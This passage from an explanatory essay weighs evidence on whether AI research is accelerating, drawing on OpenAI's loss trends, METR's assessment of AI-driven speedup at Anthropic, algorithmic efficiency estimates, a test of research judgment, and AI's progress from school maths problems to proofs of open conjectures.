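| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further capabilities that nobody can yet name |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast, although under a standard scaling law progress should have slowed. In the table's terms, the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it.

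OpenAI says it doesn't know the floor, meaning the loss that no training can remove, so it is unclear how large the recent drop really is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be 16 per cent of the removable loss if the floor were 0, 37 per cent if it were 0.5, and 71 per cent if it were 0.7. If removable loss falls with the one-sixth power of computing power, as Liu and Gore propose, those reductions would take 3, 15 and about 1,800 times as much computing power. Pachocki expects progress in perplexity to look slower near the floor, even as small gains bring larger increases in ability.

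The sevenfold figure is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on a few models from a single company and the bend was placed wherever it best fit the data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, well before 2026, so it could distort the early part of the record but hardly the recent fall. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the chart's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of unseen code was small.

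This measure missed much of the progress made before 2026. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on it as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Over that period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew about ninetyfold, from 4 minutes to roughly 6 hours, because the later stages of training improved and models learned to reason at length. Since abilities can grow this much while the loss barely changes, a sevenfold faster fall in the loss needn't mean that abilities are growing seven times as fast.

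AI capabilities don't seem to be speeding up. The Epoch index and METR's index, MCI, show no comparable break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December to explain this. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a better base model may not bring a matching gain on tests that allow a lot of reasoning.

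OpenAI doesn't attribute the fall in loss mainly to self-improvement either. In a footnote to his essay, Pachocki credits it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The loop Good described would begin if those contributions grew. Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at having clever ideas. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

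### Is AI speeding up its own research?

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for about eleven weeks in 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's report, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

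If both figures are right, Anthropic's pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 without AI's help, and AI raised it the rest of the way to 1.9. That is strong evidence for a feedback loop that human learners mostly lack. This speedup is much smaller than the twelvefold productivity gain that employees reported in informal polls, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence. People can also work much faster without speeding up the company's progress if they still have to wait for experiments to finish.

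Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The acceleration also depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR warned that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and that the years before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's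 research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on in late November.

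Both statements could be true. The pace would stay steady if AI's help roughly cancelled out the growing difficulty of the research. Progress at DeepMind might have slowed without that help. The two statements may also refer to different months, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely.

OpenAI's numbers fall between those of the other two companies. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch index, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 per cent higher, but a few unusually good or bad models could produce a difference of that size.

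OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which covers how the company's staff use AI, estimates how often coding agents completed real research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.05 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.28 |

The gains were large in either unit but depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Staff may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which would make any trend in the success rate hard to interpret.

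In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that these records are a reason to distrust the famous charts. On real tasks inside OpenAI that involved two to four hours of work, agents still failed slightly more often than they succeeded. Months earlier, METR's tests had found that the best public model could succeed half the time on tasks of about 16 hours. Naam also argues that the length of real-world tasks agents could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The gap between test results and real-world performance is convincing, and METR's own warnings about messy work gave reason to expect it. The evidence for slower growth is weaker, because it covers only a few months at one company, with a changing mix of tasks.

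Other measurements inside companies are even harder to turn into a rate of progress. Contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher's effective output at least doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. AI may well write longer programs than people do for the same task, and a company's knowledge of how to build models could grow more slowly than the amount of code it merges.

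An experiment on a public contest avoids some of these problems because it measures the result directly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain now costs about $2,500 of human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR let six AI models try to beat a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. By METR's very rough estimate, people would have gained about 4 per cent for $10,000. Stronger models have appeared since, but the test shows that an AI researcher may add little once people have found the easy improvements.

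### Algorithmic progress

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in the blog post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability. This is a notable change of emphasis for Kaplan, who was the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high.

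Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient every year, which means efficiency doubled about every four and a half months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now and 5 × 10^23 after three years. If most progress comes from more efficient algorithms, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow AI down less than a simple scaling law suggests.

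A shortage of computing power would slow AI's improvement, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This matters for λ, which measures how much extra research labour helps in the model economists use. Without the computing power to run their experiments, a million artificial researchers might achieve little more than a thousand would.

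Sixfold growth also doesn't show whether people or AI produced it. Human researchers did most of the work that led to the growth in the 2025 estimate. If AI were speeding up its own improvement, the yearly factor would rise, say from six to ten, after research was automated, and more staff or chips couldn't explain the rise. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to this kind of evidence, but it measures benchmark scores rather than efficiency.

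### Choosing what to try

Many researchers expected judgment to hold AI back longest, since it takes months to find out whether a research direction was good. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested one part of this judgment. Models designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task.

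That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would have grown tenfold in ten months, so the best models would have started at about a quarter of the experts' level and passed them within the year. An AI system would need this skill to get more out of a fixed supply of chips.

The test covers eight problems that someone else had chosen. For its November update, METR tested models on work that required more initiative and found them much less able. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of these useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI staff said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, and that staff were better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention. One pretraining researcher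 was not at all sure this would last.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a system that took months to train. An AI laboratory faces the same constraint to some extent, because it has to decide how much work to hand over and how to check it, but it can reorganise much faster than a hospital and has more reason to.

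### From word problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI's progress is easiest to compare with a person's in mathematics. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of school maths questions in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Their best system solved about 55 per cent of them, slightly fewer than a small group of children aged 9 to 12 did.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just short of a gold medal. A year later, a version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*.

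AI began solving the open problems ten months after that. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. In November AI-written proofs established VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI the same month.

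AI therefore went from school exercises to the Riemann hypothesis in about five years. Andrew Wiles read about Fermat's Last Theorem at ten and was 41 when he completed the proof. Terence Tao, who developed about as fast as any mathematician alive, won Olympiad gold at about 13 and was 28 when he and Ben Green proved their theorem on patterns in the prime numbers. Tao took about fifteen years to get from Olympiad gold to a celebrated theorem, while AI took less than one.

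The comparison is too generous to AI in one way, because no single system went through all the stages. Developers kept training new models with better methods and far larger budgets, so the five years show the progress of a research programme more than that of a single learner. The stages don't match human ages either. Human Olympiad medallists can read an analogue clock, but when Gemini won gold, the best model on a clock-reading test got only 50 per cent right, compared with 90 per cent for people.

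The breakthroughs also came more suddenly than the underlying improvement. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to solve them. A steady gain in reliability could produce such a jump, as it does for a student attempting a twenty-step proof, where every step must be correct.

Pachocki expects that deep learning research could change just as suddenly, but acknowledges that it relies more on experiments than mathematics does. OpenAI's models found the proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and a version for the proof checker Lean was ready the next day. By contrast, researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new pretraining idea works, however convincing it looks on paper.
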